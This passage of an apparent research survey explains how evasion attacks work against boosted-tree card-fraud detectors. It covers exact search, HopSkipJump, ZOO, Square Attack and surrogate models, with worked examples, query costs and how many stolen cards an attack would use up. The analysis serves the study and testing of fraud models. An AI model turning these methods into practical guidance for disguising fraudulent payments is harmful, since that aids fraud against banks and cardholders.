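The limits on changes can be arbitrary. Zeng and colleagues let no column change by more than 0.1, with numerical features measured in standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the amount were 250 euros, an attacker could change the amount by only 25 euros. The attacker couldn't change categories at all. For a Visa transaction, the Visa column could fall only from 1 to 0.9 and the Mastercard column could rise only from 0 to 0.1, so the one-hot correction would always restore Visa. Zeng and colleagues call their budget a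 stress test and say that future work should use monetary costs.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) propose a measure based on a change's cost and utility to the attacker. They consider a $200 payment from an Android phone and ask whether a change to $201, or to an iPhone, would be imperceptible. They argue that the question has no clear answer and may not matter, because a fraudster who could evade the detector by raising the payment to $2,000 would be a serious problem for the bank, however visible the change was.

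Their cost-bounded attacker looks for any feasible change that evades the model and costs no more than a fixed budget. For IEEE-CIS, they assume that the attacker can change three features: the type of device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20, and the type of payment card for $20. When these features are one-hot encoded, changing the card type is the same size as changing the device under both the L2 and L-infinity norms, but it costs 200 times as much.

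A fixed budget ignores what the attacker stands to gain. Kireev and colleagues therefore define a second, utility-bounded attacker, who goes ahead only if the profit reaches a chosen minimum:

gain − cost ≥ minimum profit

In this model, the attacker's gain is the transaction amount. An attacker who had to spend $20 on a card of a different type would lose $5 on a $15 payment but make $480 on a $500 payment. The attacker can therefore spend more on evading detection when the payment is larger. If the minimum profit is $50, the limit for a $200 payment is $150.

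With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded on 45.3 percent of the IEEE-CIS transactions that the models had originally classified correctly. With $30, it succeeded on 56.6 percent. These figures are averages over a logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, at a threshold of 0.5, so they don't give the success rate against boosted trees alone. A budget of $10 can't pay for a new card type, so the evasions that succeeded with it cost 30 cents or less. The success rate at $10 was still about four-fifths of the rate at $30.

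That price is probably too low, because it covers the final change but not the queries needed to find it. The attacker in Kireev and colleagues' model can submit any example and see its score without paying for the query. Melo and colleagues do count the risk of losing cards through trial and error, as a reason to assign a high cost to changes in the amount. Kireev and colleagues also treat the three editable features as independent. In their model, changing the card type changes nothing else, whereas a fraudster with a new card would also get a new card history.

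Kireev and colleagues point out that a bank can use this approach with only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs. If the bank's estimate is too high, it may overlook profitable attacks.

### Why PCA hides feasibility

None of these checks work properly on the ULB/Kaggle data, because PCA has mixed the original columns.

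As an invented example, let a be the card's number of payments in the past week and b the distance from the cardholder's home to the merchant, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. PCA might replace them with two new columns:

z1 = 0.8a + 0.6b

z2 = −0.6a + 0.8b

Suppose an attack lowers z1 by 1 and leaves z2 unchanged. Reversing the mixture shows that this requires a to fall by 0.8 and b by 0.6. The fraudster can choose a closer merchant but can't remove past payments from the card, so the change isn't feasible. Choosing a merchant closer by one standard deviation would instead lower z1 by 0.6 and z2 by 0.8.

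Working this out requires the weights, which the published dataset doesn't include. Without them, researchers also can't tell which columns should contain whole numbers or whether the aggregates agree with one another. Zeng and colleagues therefore apply no domain rules to this dataset and count every altered record in their tests as valid. A successful attack shows that the model's score is sensitive to changes in those columns, but the corresponding payment may be easy or impossible to make.

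Even if an attack changes only the two readable columns, time and amount, some of the hidden columns may have to change too. Any that depend on a spending total would have to change with the amount, and nobody outside the original project can calculate their new values.

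## Finding the smallest evading change when the trees are known

An attacker with a complete copy of the trees can score as many imaginary payments as they like without sending one to the bank. If they also know the cardholder's history, they can work out the smallest change that would get a payment accepted. Researchers have developed several methods for finding this change in boosted trees, but have tested them on images, physics measurements, loan applications and other data, not card payments.

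### Boxes with constant scores

Every leaf of a decision tree accepts a range of values for each feature. Together, these ranges define a region that Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, call the leaf's box. A payment reaches one leaf in every tree, so it lies where those leaves' boxes overlap, and the overlap is also a box. All payments inside it reach the same leaves and get the same score.

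The invented three-tree model splits each of three features once, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 boxes. The headphones order is in the box that scores 0.71. The score is constant within each box, so changing the order without moving it to another box doesn't change its score.

To evade detection, the attacker therefore has to reach a box with a low enough score. If they lower the headphones order to 200 euros, it scores 0.33 and is still flagged. If they also wait until an hour has passed, it scores 0.13, below the threshold of 0.2. A payment of 150 euros after three hours would fall in the same box and get the same score, so the extra change would be wasted. The smallest change that reaches a box always leads to the point nearest the original payment, so the attacker has to compare only one point per box.

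Any two of the three changes are enough here, so the attack with the lowest total cost leaves out the change with the highest cost. In the table's first two rows, the costs of 5.8 for the amount and 13.1 for the wait come from Melo and colleagues' scale. The other costs are invented.

| Cost of lowering the amount | Cost of waiting | Cost of a merchant in a familiar country | Cheapest accepted route | Total cost | Score |
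|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 13.1 | 10 | Lower amount, familiar country | 15.8 | 0.12 |
| 5.8 | 13.1 | 20 | Lower amount, wait | 18.9 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 13.1 | 10 | Wait, familiar country | 23.1 | 0.17 |

The threshold matters as much as the costs. At 0.5, the usual default in research code, any one of the three changes would count as an evasion, and the lowest cost would be 5.8 in each of the first two rows.

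Anyone can check eight boxes by hand. A model like Wu's, with 500 trees and up to seven splits on the way to a leaf, can have 128 leaves per tree, so the number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree has more than 1,000 digits. Most of these combinations are impossible, for example because one leaf requires an amount above 200 euros and another requires one below 50, but far too many remain to list.

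### The exact method

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) turned the search into a mixed-integer linear programme. In this standard kind of optimisation problem, a solver minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, and some variables must be whole numbers.

Their programme has two main groups of variables. A predicate variable p is 1 if a split condition is true and 0 if it is false. A leaf variable is 1 if the payment reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. For the three-tree model, let p1, p2 and p3 stand for the three conditions, and let t and f stand for the "true" and "false" leaves of each tree. With the costs in the first row of the table, the programme is:

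minimise 5.8(1 − p1) + 13.1(1 − p2) + 10(1 − p3)

subject to:

- t1 + f1 = 1, t2 + f2 = 1, t3 + f3 = 1
- t1 = p1, t2 = p2, t3 = p3
- −2.0 + 1.2t1 − 0.4f1 + 0.9t2 − 0.3f2 + 0.8t3 − 0.5f3 ≤ −1.39
- p1, p2 and p3 are each 0 or 1

The first line of constraints makes the payment reach exactly one leaf per tree, and the second makes that leaf agree with the split. The third requires log-odds of at most −1.39, or a score of at most 0.2. (Kantchelian and colleagues set the cut-off at log-odds of zero, a score of 0.5.) The solution is p1 = 0, p2 = 1, p3 = 0, which means lowering the amount and changing the merchant, but not waiting.

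Larger models need two more kinds of constraint. If another tree splits the amount at 50 euros, the solver must not choose an amount that is above 200 but not above 50. The constraint p(above 200) ≤ p(above 50) rules this out. In a tree with several levels, reaching a leaf also has to fix every condition on the path to it. For each split below the top one, the programme requires:

sum of leaf variables on the true side ≤ p ≤ 1 − sum of leaf variables on the false side

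If the payment reaches a leaf on the true side, the left-hand sum is 1 and p has to be 1. If it reaches a leaf on the false side, the right-hand side is 0 and p has to be 0. If it reaches neither, p is free.

The objective can be a count of the changed features, weighted by feature, or any of the usual distances. For a numerical feature, the predicates show which interval between splits the new value falls in, and the size of the change is the distance from the original value to the nearest edge of that interval. Kantchelian and colleagues also show how to add rules about valid records, such as allowing only one column in a one-hot group to be 1.

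They tried the method on an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s with an error rate of 0.25 percent. For 100 correctly classified images, they compared the smallest evading changes for seven models, including a neural network. Despite their accuracy, the boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade under all four distance measures. However, every pixel in these images can change independently, unlike the features of a card payment.

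### Why the general problem is hard

Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that finding any input with a score on the desired side of the cut-off, not necessarily the nearest, is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the classic logic problem of deciding whether any true-or-false values satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". Kantchelian and colleagues turn each clause into a small tree. With 13 clauses, a tree gives +1 if its clause is satisfied and −13 if it isn't. The trees add up to 13 when all the clauses are satisfied, and to 12 − 13 = −1 or lower when any clause fails. Since the total is positive only if the values solve the logic problem, a fast method for evading any tree ensemble would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

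Real fraud detectors are not built from logic puzzles, and a low-scoring payment is easy to find because most genuine payments are low-scoring. The difficulty lies in finding one close to a given fraud. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, worked out more precisely what makes the search slow. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, they showed that exact search takes a time of the order of whichever is smaller:

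n^K or (2Kn)^d

The second expression means that a fraudster who can edit only a few features has an easier search, because d counts only those features, however many the model uses. If the fraudster can edit three features and the trees split each at 200 different values, there are 201³ boxes, or about 8.1 million. Wu's models took 4 microseconds or so to score a payment, and at that speed a laptop could check every box in about half a minute. Recomputing aggregated features for each candidate would make this slower, but the search still wouldn't require a clever algorithm.

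Exact search has also improved for models with many free features. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) studies counterfactual explanations, which tell someone, for instance, what they would have to change to get a loan. Finding the smallest such change is the same problem an attacker has to solve. The method uses one variable per numerical feature, which records the interval the feature's value falls in, instead of a yes-or-no variable for every split. It can also weight changes to each feature differently and hold chosen features constant.

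The paper compares its new method with an improved mixed-integer method on ten datasets, using models of 100 trees, each up to five splits deep. Given 15 minutes per case, both methods found a provably smallest change in more than 99 percent of cases for XGBoost, and the new method was faster. The paper gives exact times for random forests. On the German Credit loan data, the new method took a median of 3.4 seconds, compared with 13.9 for the older method.

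Khouna and colleagues can also require the altered record to pass an isolation forest, a model that detects unusual records. Without this requirement, only 68 percent of the smallest changes on German Credit passed. With it, all of them did, and the median search time rose to 12.2 seconds. An anomaly check behind a fraud model would therefore slow an exact attack and probably force larger changes, but an attacker who knew the check could include it in the search.

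### Changing one feature at a time

For large models, Kantchelian and colleagues offer a faster method that isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. It repeatedly changes the single feature that moves the score furthest toward the other class, and stops when the classification flips.

Scoring every possible value of every feature from scratch would be slow. Kantchelian and colleagues use a faster method called symbolic prediction, which goes through each tree once and records which leaves the attacker could reach by changing one feature, and what values would lead there. It abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing two features. Adding up the results over all the trees shows which change is best. For a model with S splits in total, the running time grows roughly as S log S, whereas the direct approach also multiplies S by the number of trees. The method was fast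 enough to produce more than 11 million altered images to train a more robust model.

For the headphones order, the method would first lower the amount, which reduces the log-odds by 1.6. It would then choose a familiar country over waiting, because that reduces the log-odds by 1.3 rather than 1.2. The payment would then be accepted after two changes, the fewest possible. But the method ignores costs. If the familiar merchant costs 20, as in the second row of the table, this route costs 25.8, when 18.9 would have been enough.

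It can also get stuck if a useful leaf requires two features to change together and neither change helps alone.

### Starting from a payment that the model accepts

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, work in the opposite direction. Their attack begins with an input that already evades the model and moves it closer to the original. It keeps track of the leaf tuple, the list of leaves that the input reaches, one per tree. The steps are:

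1. Draw 20 random inputs that the model misclassifies and move each one towards the original for as long as it stays misclassified. Carry out the remaining steps from each starting point and keep the best result.
2. Write down the leaf tuple, and find the point in its box that is nearest to the original.
3. Find the trees whose leaves stop that point from getting any nearer.
4. For each of those trees, try every other leaf that is compatible with the leaves of all the other trees.
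5. Discard the tuples that no longer evade the model, and move to the nearest one left.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no swap brings the input nearer.

The attack then makes small random changes to escape from a poor stopping point, and gives up after 300 failed attempts.

Suppose the attack starts from a 90-euro payment in a familiar country, five hours after the card's last purchase, with a score of 0.04. The point in that payment's box nearest to the headphones order is a 200-euro payment in a familiar country, exactly one hour after the last purchase. Swapping one leaf undoes one of the three changes, and the model accepts the payment whichever change is undone. With the costs in the first row of the table, the attack undoes the wait, which lowers the cost by 13.1 to 15.8. Undoing either remaining change would get the payment flagged, so the attack stops there, which in this case is the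 true minimum.

Swapping leaves has an advantage over changing features one at a time because a single swap can change several features together. On handwritten digits, with the random changes at the end turned off, Zhang and colleagues' attack found changes with an average L2 distance of 0.108, compared with 0.229 for a version that moved one feature at a time.

In tests with XGBoost models and the L-infinity distance, the full attack's changes were at most 25 percent larger than the exact method's minimum on the six non-image datasets, and 49 to 115 percent larger on the three image datasets. The attack was also much faster on big models. On HIGGS, a set of particle physics measurements, it took 0.036 seconds per example, compared with 52 minutes for the exact method, and the average distances were the same to three decimal places.

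Fraud data are tabular, so the results for the non-image datasets are probably the better guide. But Zhang and colleagues let every feature change and measured the size of a change by distance rather than money. They say the attack can use other measures. An attacker could presumably also restrict the swaps to editable features, though the attack might then get stuck more often.

### Attacking thousands of payments

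A bank testing its model needs evading versions of thousands of frauds. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that attacks on the same model keep changing the same features. In 10,000 altered examples for each of two datasets, handwritten digits and web spam, more than 90 percent of the features were each changed in at most 5 percent of the examples.

The method first attacks a few hundred examples and counts how often each feature changes. It starts with the most frequently changed 5 percent of features and tests whether searching only those would miss too many evasions. If so, it tries 10, 20 and 30 percent in turn, and uses 40 percent if none of those passes. The test is meant to give 90 percent confidence that the restricted search misses fewer than a quarter of the evasions that a full search would find.

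All the other features keep their original values, so the program can shrink the trees. Suppose a tree splits on whether the card's average weekly spend is above 150 euros, and this card's average is 90. The card always takes the "no" branch, so the program can delete the split and its "yes" branch. The same pruning works for features that a fraudster can't influence, and in that case it doesn't exclude any change the fraudster could make.

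Cascioli and colleagues tested two versions of the method. The pruned version searches only the selected features. The mixed version does the same under a strict time limit, then searches all the features if it has found nothing. They applied each version to the exact method and to Veritas, the algorithm from Devos and colleagues' paper.

Veritas looks for the most extreme score within a fixed distance of the original, instead of the smallest change. To find the lowest fraud score, it would choose leaves one tree at a time. For each partial choice, it adds the values of the chosen leaves to the lowest value still possible in each remaining tree, then continues with the partial choice that has the lowest total. This avoids searching most of the combinations that can't give the lowest score. On HIGGS, 10,000 attacks on an XGBoost model took 20 seconds with Veritas and 3.3 hours with the exact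 method.

Across ten datasets, with XGBoost and two kinds of random forest, the pruned search was on average 9 times as fast as the full search, and the mixed search was 4 times as fast. For XGBoost alone, the averages were 4.7 and 2.7. The selected subsets held 17 percent of the features on average. The pruned search missed 7.5 percent of the evasions, within the 25 percent allowed.

The mixed version finds an evading change whenever the full search would, so using it doesn't change the measured success rate. But it can return a larger change than necessary, because it stops if changing only the selected features is enough to evade the model. A bank that used it to measure the average smallest change would overestimate the model's robustness.

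Cascioli and colleagues saw no consistent speedup on datasets with fewer than 25 features. Fraud detectors often have hundreds, so the method should in principle suit them. But if an attacker can edit only a handful of those features, fixing the others already removes most of the search, and there may be little left to speed up.

### The same question from the defender's side

Robustness verification determines how much an attacker would have to change an input to get it misclassified. In the first row of the table, an exact search finds that the smallest evading change is 15.8. From this search, the fraudster learns which change to make, and the bank learns that no attack on this payment limited to a change of 15 can succeed.

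When exact search takes too long, attacks and verification methods can still bound the size of the smallest evading change. An attack that finds an evading change of size 18.9 proves that the minimum is at most 18.9, though a smaller one may exist. A verification method gives a lower bound by proving that no change below some size, such as 12, evades the classifier, but it doesn't necessarily find a larger change that does.

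Chen and colleagues' method gets such a guarantee by computing a lower bound on the fraud score. It can add up the lowest leaf value within reach in every tree, and if the total is above the threshold, no attack within the limit can work. This bound may be lower than any real transaction could score, because the lowest leaf in one tree might require an amount below 200 euros and the lowest in another an amount above 500. Merging the two trees and keeping only the compatible pairs of leaves removes this error. The more trees the method merges, the closer it gets to the exact answer and the longer it takes.

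On the HIGGS dataset, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest change that altered an XGBoost model's prediction averaged 0.0028. The exact method took 68 minutes per example to find it. Chen and colleagues' method took 1.3 seconds and gave a guaranteed lower bound averaging 0.0022. A decision-based attack found changes averaging 0.015, about five times the true minimum, so its result alone would have overstated the model's robustness.

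Verification can still be slow. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that it took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and that the time grew exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted trees took about a tenth as long to verify as random forests, but the two kinds of model also differed in depth and number of trees, so the gap may not come from boosting itself.

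### A yardstick for black-box attacks

Few fraudsters will ever have a copy of an issuer's trees, but the issuer can use these methods to measure how much a weaker attack has missed. If a black-box attack evades the model on 20 of 100 frauds, the model may be robust on the other 80, or the attack may have failed to find the evasions. If an exact search with the same limit on the size of the change finds evasions for 70 of the 100, the black-box attack missed 50.

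In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on HIGGS, the decision-based attack HopSkipJump found changes three times as large as the smallest that would evade the classifier. On handwritten digits, its changes were more than eight times as large as the smallest.

The comparison is fair only if both attacks use the same threshold, editable features and measure of the size of a change. An exact search that ignores some of the limits on real payments may find a payment that is impossible to make, but a real fraudster would still need a change at least as large to evade the classifier.

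Holding the aggregated features fixed removes that guarantee, because lowering the amount also lowers the card's 24-hour total, which might move the payment to a lower-scoring leaf that the search had ruled out. A bank that verified its model this way could declare a payment safe even though a fraudster could evade the model just by spending less.

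## Attacks that query the detector

An attacker who has no copy of the model can search for a change that evades detection by submitting altered payments and watching the results. Two algorithms, Boundary and HopSkipJump, need only the accept or decline decision. ZOO, Square Attack and most greedy searches also need the fraud score. Researchers designed the four named algorithms for image classifiers, whose scores change smoothly with the input. The scores of boosted trees change in jumps, which can make ZOO almost useless but does little to stop Square Attack.

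### Tracing the edge of the accepted region

Boundary starts from a record that the model already accepts, however different it is from the fraud, and gradually makes it more like the fraud. It repeats these steps:

1. Move the record a little in a random direction that keeps it about as far from the original fraud as before.
2. Move it a little closer to the original.
3. Keep the new record if the model accepts it, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
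4. Lengthen the steps if most recent trials succeeded, and shorten them if most failed.

HopSkipJump also starts from an accepted record, but uses the decisions to work out which way to go:

1. Draw a line from the accepted record to the original fraud, and use binary search to find the point where the decision changes.
2. Submit many slightly altered copies of that point, and compare the changes that the model accepts with those it declines. The difference gives a direction that leads further into the accepted region.
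3. Move in that direction, and return to step 1.

Suppose HopSkipJump attacks the headphones order in the three-tree model, starting from a 90-euro payment made in a familiar country five hours after the card's last purchase. The model's decision changes halfway along the line between that payment and the order. At that point, the amount is 285 euros, the wait is 160 minutes, and the column that is 1 for a new country and 0 for a familiar one has the value 0.5. Finding this point to within a thousandth of the line's length takes ten queries.

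The altered copies in step 2 then show only that the country matters. The amount is 85 euros from its split and the wait is 100 minutes from its own, so small changes to either have no effect. This is typical of trees, because the accepted region is made of boxes and each face of a box comes from a split on one feature. The direction is correct, but it reflects only the nearest splits.

With enough rounds, HopSkipJump should bring the amount back to 480 euros and shorten the wait to one hour, so the payment would differ from the original only in the familiar country and the wait. These two changes cost 23.1 in total, using the first row of the earlier table. Lowering the amount and choosing a familiar country would cost only 15.8, but to reach that combination the attack would first have to move the payment away from the original again.

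With unlimited queries, both algorithms still usually evade boosted trees. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) tested them on XGBoost, LightGBM, a third gradient-boosting implementation and a random forest. On data about hateful Twitter users and intensive-care patients, the attacks succeeded on 98 to 100 percent of the records that the models originally classified correctly.

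The attacks succeeded less often on a third dataset, on video transmission quality. The Boundary attack evaded XGBoost on 81.7 percent of records and LightGBM on 73.7 percent, while HopSkipJump's success rate ranged from 50 to 67.9 percent across the four models. Only 9 of the 23 features in the video data were editable, compared with 109 of 115 in the Twitter data and 45 of 74 in the hospital data. The datasets differ in other ways too, but card fraud detectors also have few editable features, so the video results are probably the better guide to how well these attacks would work against them.

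### Estimating slopes or making random jumps

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the slope that attacks on neural networks would normally calculate. It changes one feature by a small step h, and divides the resulting change in a loss by h:

estimated slope = (loss after the step − loss before the step) / h

The loss measures how far the attack is from success. ZOO lowers the feature if the slope of the loss is positive and raises it if the slope is negative.

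On boosted trees, most of these slopes are zero because a tiny step rarely leaves the box. The estimate is non-zero only when the step crosses a split, and then it is huge. Going from 200 to 200.01 euros raises the log-odds by 1.6, a slope of 160 per euro, which is useless for predicting the log-odds at 210 euros.

Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating slopes. It picks a random group of features (in an image, a square of pixels), pushes each feature up or down as far as the attack budget allows, and keeps the change if the score moves in the right direction. These large changes can cross tree splits that a tiny step would miss. The groups get smaller as the search goes on.

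*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) reports a large difference for attacks on XGBoost models trained on computer-security data. The attacks could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The paper averages the model's accuracy over limits from zero to that maximum, so a lower average means a more effective attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
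|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 network traffic | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT network traffic | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 encrypted traffic | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

ZOO did badly even though it used more queries. On the phishing data, it used 980 per record at each limit, while Square Attack used 150. In a separate test on the same data, increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 left the average accuracy unchanged at 0.920. A bank that tested its boosted trees only with ZOO could easily conclude that they were almost impossible to evade.

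Square Attack is probably less dangerous in practice than Rajhans and Khawarev's results suggest, because they did not require altered records to be valid or limit which features the attack could change. But its advantage over ZOO should carry over to fraud detectors, because that advantage comes from the way trees divide up the data. Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack as their main method for comparing XGBoost with other models on card fraud data.

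### Aiming at the wrong threshold

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella and colleagues found that an attack can also fail because its software uses the wrong threshold. They trained XGBoost on the German Credit loan data, treating bad credit risks as frauds. Their threshold of 0.192 maximised the F2 score, which combines precision and recall but favours recall. At this threshold, the model flagged 82 of the bad risks in the test set, or 91 percent. The researchers then used the Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO attacks to try to get those 82 applications accepted.

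They ran each attack in five configurations, starting with the standard version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used software library. Each later configuration added one modification to the previous one. The last two columns list the results for Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO, in that order.

| Configuration | Success rate of all three attacks | Invalid values | Changed fields that investigators check |
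|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 0% | – | – |
| True threshold | 100% | 47.6%, 87.0%, 1.6% | – |
| Valid values only | 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 592, 554, 159 |
| Weighted distance | 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 214, 465, 133 |
| Non-editable fields fixed | 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 228, 418, 153 |

The standard attacks failed on every application because the library counts any score below 0.5 as a success, so they stopped too early. For the headphones order, the library would report an evasion once the amount fell to 200 euros, but the system would still decline the payment because its threshold is 0.2.

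The standard attacks made no changes to applications that the model rejected but the library already counted as accepted. One such application had a score of 0.275, which ZOO lowered to 0.127 when given the correct threshold. Such cases must have been common, because on the validation set the model flagged 95.2 percent of bad risks at a threshold of 0.192 but only 38.1 percent at 0.5. About six in ten of the flagged bad risks therefore scored between the two thresholds.

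Passing the right threshold to Boundary and HopSkipJump was enough to correct them, but ZOO also needed a new loss. ZOO searches for the record that minimises:

squared distance from the original + r × loss

Here r sets how much evasion matters compared with staying close to the original. With p for the fraud score and τ for the decision threshold, the two versions of the loss are:

standard loss = max(log p − log(1 − p), 0)

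new loss = max(p − τ, 0)

The standard loss reaches zero at a score of 0.5, where fraud and non-fraud are equally likely. Beyond that point, further changes only increase the distance from the original transaction. The new loss instead reaches zero at the detector's actual decision threshold.

| Payment in the three-tree model | Score | Standard loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original headphones order | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
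| Amount lowered to 200 euros | 0.33 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Amount lowered and an hour's wait | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers and banks risk making this mistake when they run standard software on a model's scores. A bank that made it could take the 0 percent as proof that its model was robust, when the true figure was 100 percent. A fraudster who attacked a live system with Boundary or HopSkipJump wouldn't make the mistake, because the bank's decisions already reflect its own threshold.

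The share of invalid values depends on how each algorithm changes a record. HopSkipJump mixes an accepted record with the original, so a field that differs between the two can end up with an intermediate value, such as 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. Boundary has a similar problem because it changes many fields at once. ZOO starts from the original and changes one field at a time, which probably explains why only 1.6 percent of its values were invalid. Before the researchers weighted the distance, ZOO also altered fewer of the 10 fields that investigators were assumed to check, an average of 1.9 compared with 7.2 for Boundary.

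ZOO had a perfect success rate in Cartella and colleagues' experiments but failed in Rajhans and Khawarev's. One likely reason is that Cartella and colleagues penalised large changes but didn't forbid them, while Rajhans and Khawarev limited each feature's change to 0.3 standard deviations. A larger step h would also help ZOO, since it would cross more splits. In a yes-or-no column, a step of 1 changes one answer to the other.

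The loan model was also very different from a card fraud detector. With a precision of 42.5 percent, it must have flagged about 193 of the 300 test applications, including more than half of the good ones. No card issuer could decline that many genuine payments. Such a strict model leaves fewer acceptable records for an attacker to find, which makes the 100 percent result more impressive. But the attacker could edit 16 of the 20 fields, far more than a fraudster controls in a card payment. Cartella and colleagues report similar results on the IEEE-CIS card data but omit the details for lack of space.

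### Searching over changes a fraudster could make

Melo and colleagues provide much more direct evidence about card fraud. They attacked their LightGBM model, whose data covered about 34 million online card payments. Each attack had to stay within a budget on their cost scale.

Many of the possible changes are choices between separate options, such as one card or another, so estimating slopes makes little sense. Melo and colleagues compared four ways of searching through the options:

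- Random search decides by chance which features to change in each trial, then draws new values for them. It makes 500 independent trials per fraud and succeeds if any of them switches the model's decision.
- Greedy coordinate search goes through the features in random order. For each one it tries every category, or a grid of numerical values, and keeps a change that lowers the score. It stops when a full pass brings no improvement.
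- Cost-efficient coordinate search works in the same way, but chooses the value that lowers the score most for its cost.
- Greedy search tries the values of every feature before each change, and makes the best change it finds.

The order of the changes matters when the budget is tight. Suppose a fraudster has a budget of 18 for the headphones order, with the costs in the first row of the earlier table. Greedy search lowers the amount and then chooses a familiar country, which gets the payment accepted at a total cost of 15.8. A coordinate search that happens to start with the time uses 13.1 of the budget on waiting. The remaining 4.9 is too little for either of the other changes, so the search stops at a score of 0.43.

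Random search succeeded on roughly 20 percent of frauds when its budget was small and 80 percent when it was large. Using a new card number and switching to a completely different card were especially effective. Some of the success at higher budgets therefore comes from using another stolen card, which fraudsters can do without an algorithm.

Melo and colleagues left time shifts out of the comparison between the four methods to save computing time. Standard greedy search did best, beating random search at nearly every budget. Of the two cost-efficient methods, coordinate search beat greedy search at most budgets, but neither beat random search except at the largest budget.

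Random search has an advantage over the other three methods because it needs only the accept or decline decision. The others compare fraud scores, which a fraudster is unlikely to see. Lunghi found that a naive attack with random samples outperformed all the established attacks in the comparison once the tests took account of the specifics of credit card fraud detection. Sophisticated algorithms developed for images may therefore be of little use to a card fraudster.

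### Could a fraudster afford the queries?

Cartella and colleagues report no query counts, and Melo and colleagues report none for greedy search. The other figures vary enormously.

| Study and attack | Boosted target and data | Queries per altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Itzhakev and colleagues, Boundary and HopSkipJump | XGBoost, LightGBM and another implementation; Twitter, hospital and video data | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands |
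| Rajhans and Khawarev, ZOO | XGBoost; phishing data | 980 at each limit |
| Rajhans and Khawarev, HopSkipJump | XGBoost; security data | At least 160 at each limit |
| Rajhans and Khawarev, Square Attack | XGBoost; security data | 150 |
| Melo and colleagues, random search | LightGBM; online card payments | Up to 500 |

HopSkipJump needs many queries because it draws new samples every time it estimates a direction. Itzhakev and colleagues used 500 samples for the first estimate and allowed 50 rounds on the Twitter and hospital data. The number of samples grows with the square root of the round number, so a full run takes about 120,000 queries to alter one record.

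A bank can run these queries on its own model quickly. Wu's models took about 4 microseconds to score a payment, so 120,000 scores would take about half a second, plus the time needed to update the aggregated features. A fraudster, however, has to make a payment on a stolen card for every query. HopSkipJump takes its samples at the edge of the accepted region, so the system should decline roughly half of them. If every decline blocks a card, disguising a single payment would use up about 250 cards in the first 500 samples alone. Even Rajhans and Khawarev's much smaller budget of 160 samples would use up about 80.

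Random search looks less effective with a realistic number of attempts. If each random trial has a 0.5 percent chance of evading the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent over 500 trials but only 5 percent over ten. Melo and colleagues' success rates therefore apply to a bank testing its own model, and a fraudster with a handful of cards would succeed much less often.

Some newer attacks appear to need far fewer queries. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a decision-based attack for data that mixes numbers and categories. The attack makes larger and larger random changes until the decision flips, uses binary search to approach the boundary, then moves one feature at a time back towards its original value. With at most ten iterations, it succeeded on 95.8 percent of cases against XGBoost on a dataset of credit card applications rather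 than payments.

But an iteration isn't the same as a query. Kazoom and colleagues calculate the maximum number of queries for the last stage alone by multiplying the number of features by the number of updates allowed for each, which gives 150 for 15 features and ten updates per feature. The attack also uses SHAP values to choose what to change. These values measure how much each feature contributed to the model's output. A fraudster who saw only decisions would need extra queries to estimate them, or another model to calculate them from.

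A fraudster could avoid most of the queries by building a surrogate model and searching for evasions on that. Itzhakev and colleagues' transfer attacks sent only one query per record to the target. *Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) combines this approach with semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled records and many unlabelled ones. This could suit an attacker who knows the outcome of only a few payments.

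Xiao and colleagues generate the altered transactions with a nonlinear optimisation model and propose an index for comparing the security of different detectors. On two real datasets, all six supervised models, which learn from transactions labelled as fraud or genuine, largely lost their ability to identify frauds. Two unsupervised models, which don't use labels, were less affected. The abstract reports results by type of model rather than by algorithm, so it is weaker evidence about boosted trees than Melo and colleagues' benchmark. The results do suggest that limiting queries won't protect a bank if the attacker can get enough data to train a surrogate.

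## Attacks built on a surrogate model

An attacker with a surrogate can do all the searching offline and send the bank only the finished payment. The method has four steps:

1. Get transactions that resemble the bank's, with labels that show which ones were frauds.
2. Train a surrogate on them.
3. Search for a feasible change that makes the surrogate accept the fraud. The attacker knows every detail of the surrogate, so even the exact methods for known trees will work.
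4. Submit the altered payment once.

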